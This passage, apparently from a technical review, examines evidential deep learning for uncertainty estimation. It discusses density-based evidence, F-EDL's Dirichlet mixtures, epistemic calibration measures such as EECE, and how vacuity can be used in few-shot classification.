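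With many features, even an exact density would not make evidence a reliable measure of a model's knowledge. Suppose a class has 384 independent, normally distributed features. The log density at a random member of the class has a standard deviation of about 14, so the densities at two ordinary members can easily differ by a factor of a million. One would have a vacuity near 0 and the other near 1, although the classifier has the same information about the class in both cases.

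The evidence also depends on the units of the features, because a density is a number of examples per unit of volume. Stretching all 384 features by 1% divides the density, and therefore the evidence, by 46, even though the images haven't changed. The inputs keep the same order when ranked by evidence, but a vacuity of 0.5 again has no fixed meaning.

Reducing the features to a few dimensions makes their density easier to estimate but can discard the information that identifies out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Shen and colleagues tried this with Posterior Network, an earlier evidential method that estimates a separate density for each class. With two features, it assigned high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the backbone had placed the OOD images in the same region as the known ones.

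A few-shot user could instead estimate the density from the many base-class images. That would show whether a query resembles the backbone's training data, but not how well five support images cover the new classes. Learning the typical scatter of a class from practice episodes, as MetaQDA does, seems more promising, because the support set is then needed only to locate each class.

### Uncertainty that falls in practice

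Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, change the distribution instead. Their F-EDL outputs the usual parameters α, a set of class weights p and a number τ. Together they define a mixture of Dirichlet distributions:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k\,\text{Dir}(\alpha + \tau\, \mathbf{e}_k)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_k$ is 1 for class k and 0 for the others. Each part of the mixture adds τ units to a different class. This lets the network express that an image is almost certainly either a dog or a cat, which a single Dirichlet distribution can't do.

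For example, with α = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), τ = 10 and equal weights on the first two classes, the mixture's average probabilities are 0.40 for each of those classes and 0.07 for each of the others. An ordinary Dirichlet distribution with parameters (6, 6, 1, 1, 1) has the same averages and the same strength. Yoon and Kim measure epistemic uncertainty by the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, which is 0.25 for the mixture and 0.04 for the ordinary distribution.

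Yoon and Kim report that F-EDL's epistemic uncertainty falls with more data, which Shen and colleagues did not find in other evidential methods. The loss doesn't explain this fall, because neither of its terms, the expected squared error and a squared error on the weights p, depends on the number of examples. In the coin example, the loss is lowest at complete certainty after four tosses as well as after 400.

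The decrease must therefore come from how the network trains and generalises. With more data, the network may train for more steps, or the test images may lie closer to training images. F-EDL also limits how sharply its outputs can change between inputs, which may keep the evidence from growing too fast. Uncertainty must fall with more data if it measures the model's lack of knowledge, but it would also fall in a network that just added evidence at every training step.

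### A test of epistemic calibration

A stricter test would compare a model's stated uncertainty with its actual errors. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, June 2026) proposes one for two-class problems. It groups predictions by their whole distribution over probabilities, rather than by their average probability as ordinary calibration does. Hoarau calls a classifier epistemically calibrated if the share of positives in each group equals the average of that group's distribution.

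Checking calibration separately for high-vacuity and low-vacuity queries can reveal errors that ECE misses. Suppose a classifier is 70% confident on every query, but gets 50% right on the half with high vacuity and 90% right on the half with low vacuity. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero. But it is not epistemically calibrated, because a user could improve on its stated confidence by looking at vacuity.

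Hoarau's error measure, EECE, takes probabilities φ from the distribution, computes their average squared distance from the observed share r, and compares this with the distribution's variance. If the distribution's mean is m, then

$$E\big[(r-\varphi)^2\big] - \text{Var}(\varphi) = (r-m)^2$$

Because the variance cancels, EECE is, apart from binning errors, the squared calibration error of the average prediction, computed in finer groups. For a fair coin, complete certainty that it is fair and complete ignorance of its bias both get a perfect score. EECE can show that a classifier uses its uncertainty poorly, but not whether the stated amount of uncertainty is right.

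Hoarau found an EECE of 0.07 for a random forest trained on 10 examples of a synthetic problem and 0.007 with more than 50. The square roots of these values give typical errors in the average prediction of roughly 26 and 8 percentage points. Adding noise to the training data raised the error almost tenfold.

Hoarau split CIFAR-10 into ten problems, each separating one class from the rest. Among the methods that produce a genuine distribution of predictions, the random forest did worst on these problems. Bayesian logistic regression was second worst, although it had been almost perfect on the synthetic data, where a straight boundary is correct. MC-Dropout and DropConnect, which randomly switch off parts of a network, did well. The experiments did not include an evidential network.

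*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) uses a definition that does test the size of the stated variance. Among inputs with the same stated mean and variance, the true probabilities must have that variance. Suppose the stated mean is 0.5 for two groups of images. In one group, every image is ambiguous, so the variance should be zero. In the other, half of the images certainly belong to the class and half certainly don't, so the variance should be 0.25, and a better model could classify them all. With one label per image, both groups show 50% positives, so you can't tell from the labels which kind of group you have.

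### Vacuity with one to twenty examples per class

The objection matters least when evidence is used only to rank queries. Jürgens and colleagues point out that OOD detection needs only relative uncertainty, and suggest that evidential scores may work as rough estimates of density. Shen and colleagues give a similar explanation, comparing Dirichlet strength with energy scores, which detect OOD inputs by the overall level of a network's outputs. When they replaced the evidential loss with a simple squared distance to a fixed target, detection was about as good.

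A few-shot user can therefore rank the queries in an episode by vacuity and reject those with the highest vacuity, if tests on similar episodes show that this works. The rejection threshold should come from episodes with the same number of classes, examples per class and training settings, because each of these can change vacuity. The benefit may still be small. In the I-EDL tests, ranking by strength instead of confidence changed the AUROC by at most 2.6 points.

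Vacuity can also help correct confidence. The user can group predictions from practice episodes by both confidence and vacuity, then measure each group's accuracy. With 25 groups, pooling 600 episodes of 75 queries would give an average of 1,800 queries per group, compared with only three from a single episode. The corrected probabilities are based on observed accuracy, so the method does not require vacuity to measure a lack of knowledge.

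The objection does mean that vacuity can't be read as an amount of ignorance. A vacuity of 0.05 doesn't mean the support set was large enough, and 0.8 doesn't mean more labels would help. With a fixed λ, a layer that fits its support images perfectly under the logarithmic loss gives them the same vacuity with one example per class as with twenty. Its vacuity on queries may still change, but only because the layer generalises differently. The evidential baseline for Bayesian-PEFT illustrates the risk, since its ECE was higher with twenty examples per class than with one.

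Users also can't rely on vacuity to separate unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones, because the balance between vacuity and dissonance depends on the penalty weight. A better way to decide whether more labels are worth buying is to vary the support set and see how much the predictions change. This takes little compute with a frozen backbone, since each repetition trains only a small classifier. A user with five examples per class can leave out one from each class in turn, but a user with only one example per class has to estimate this change from practice episodes on other classes.
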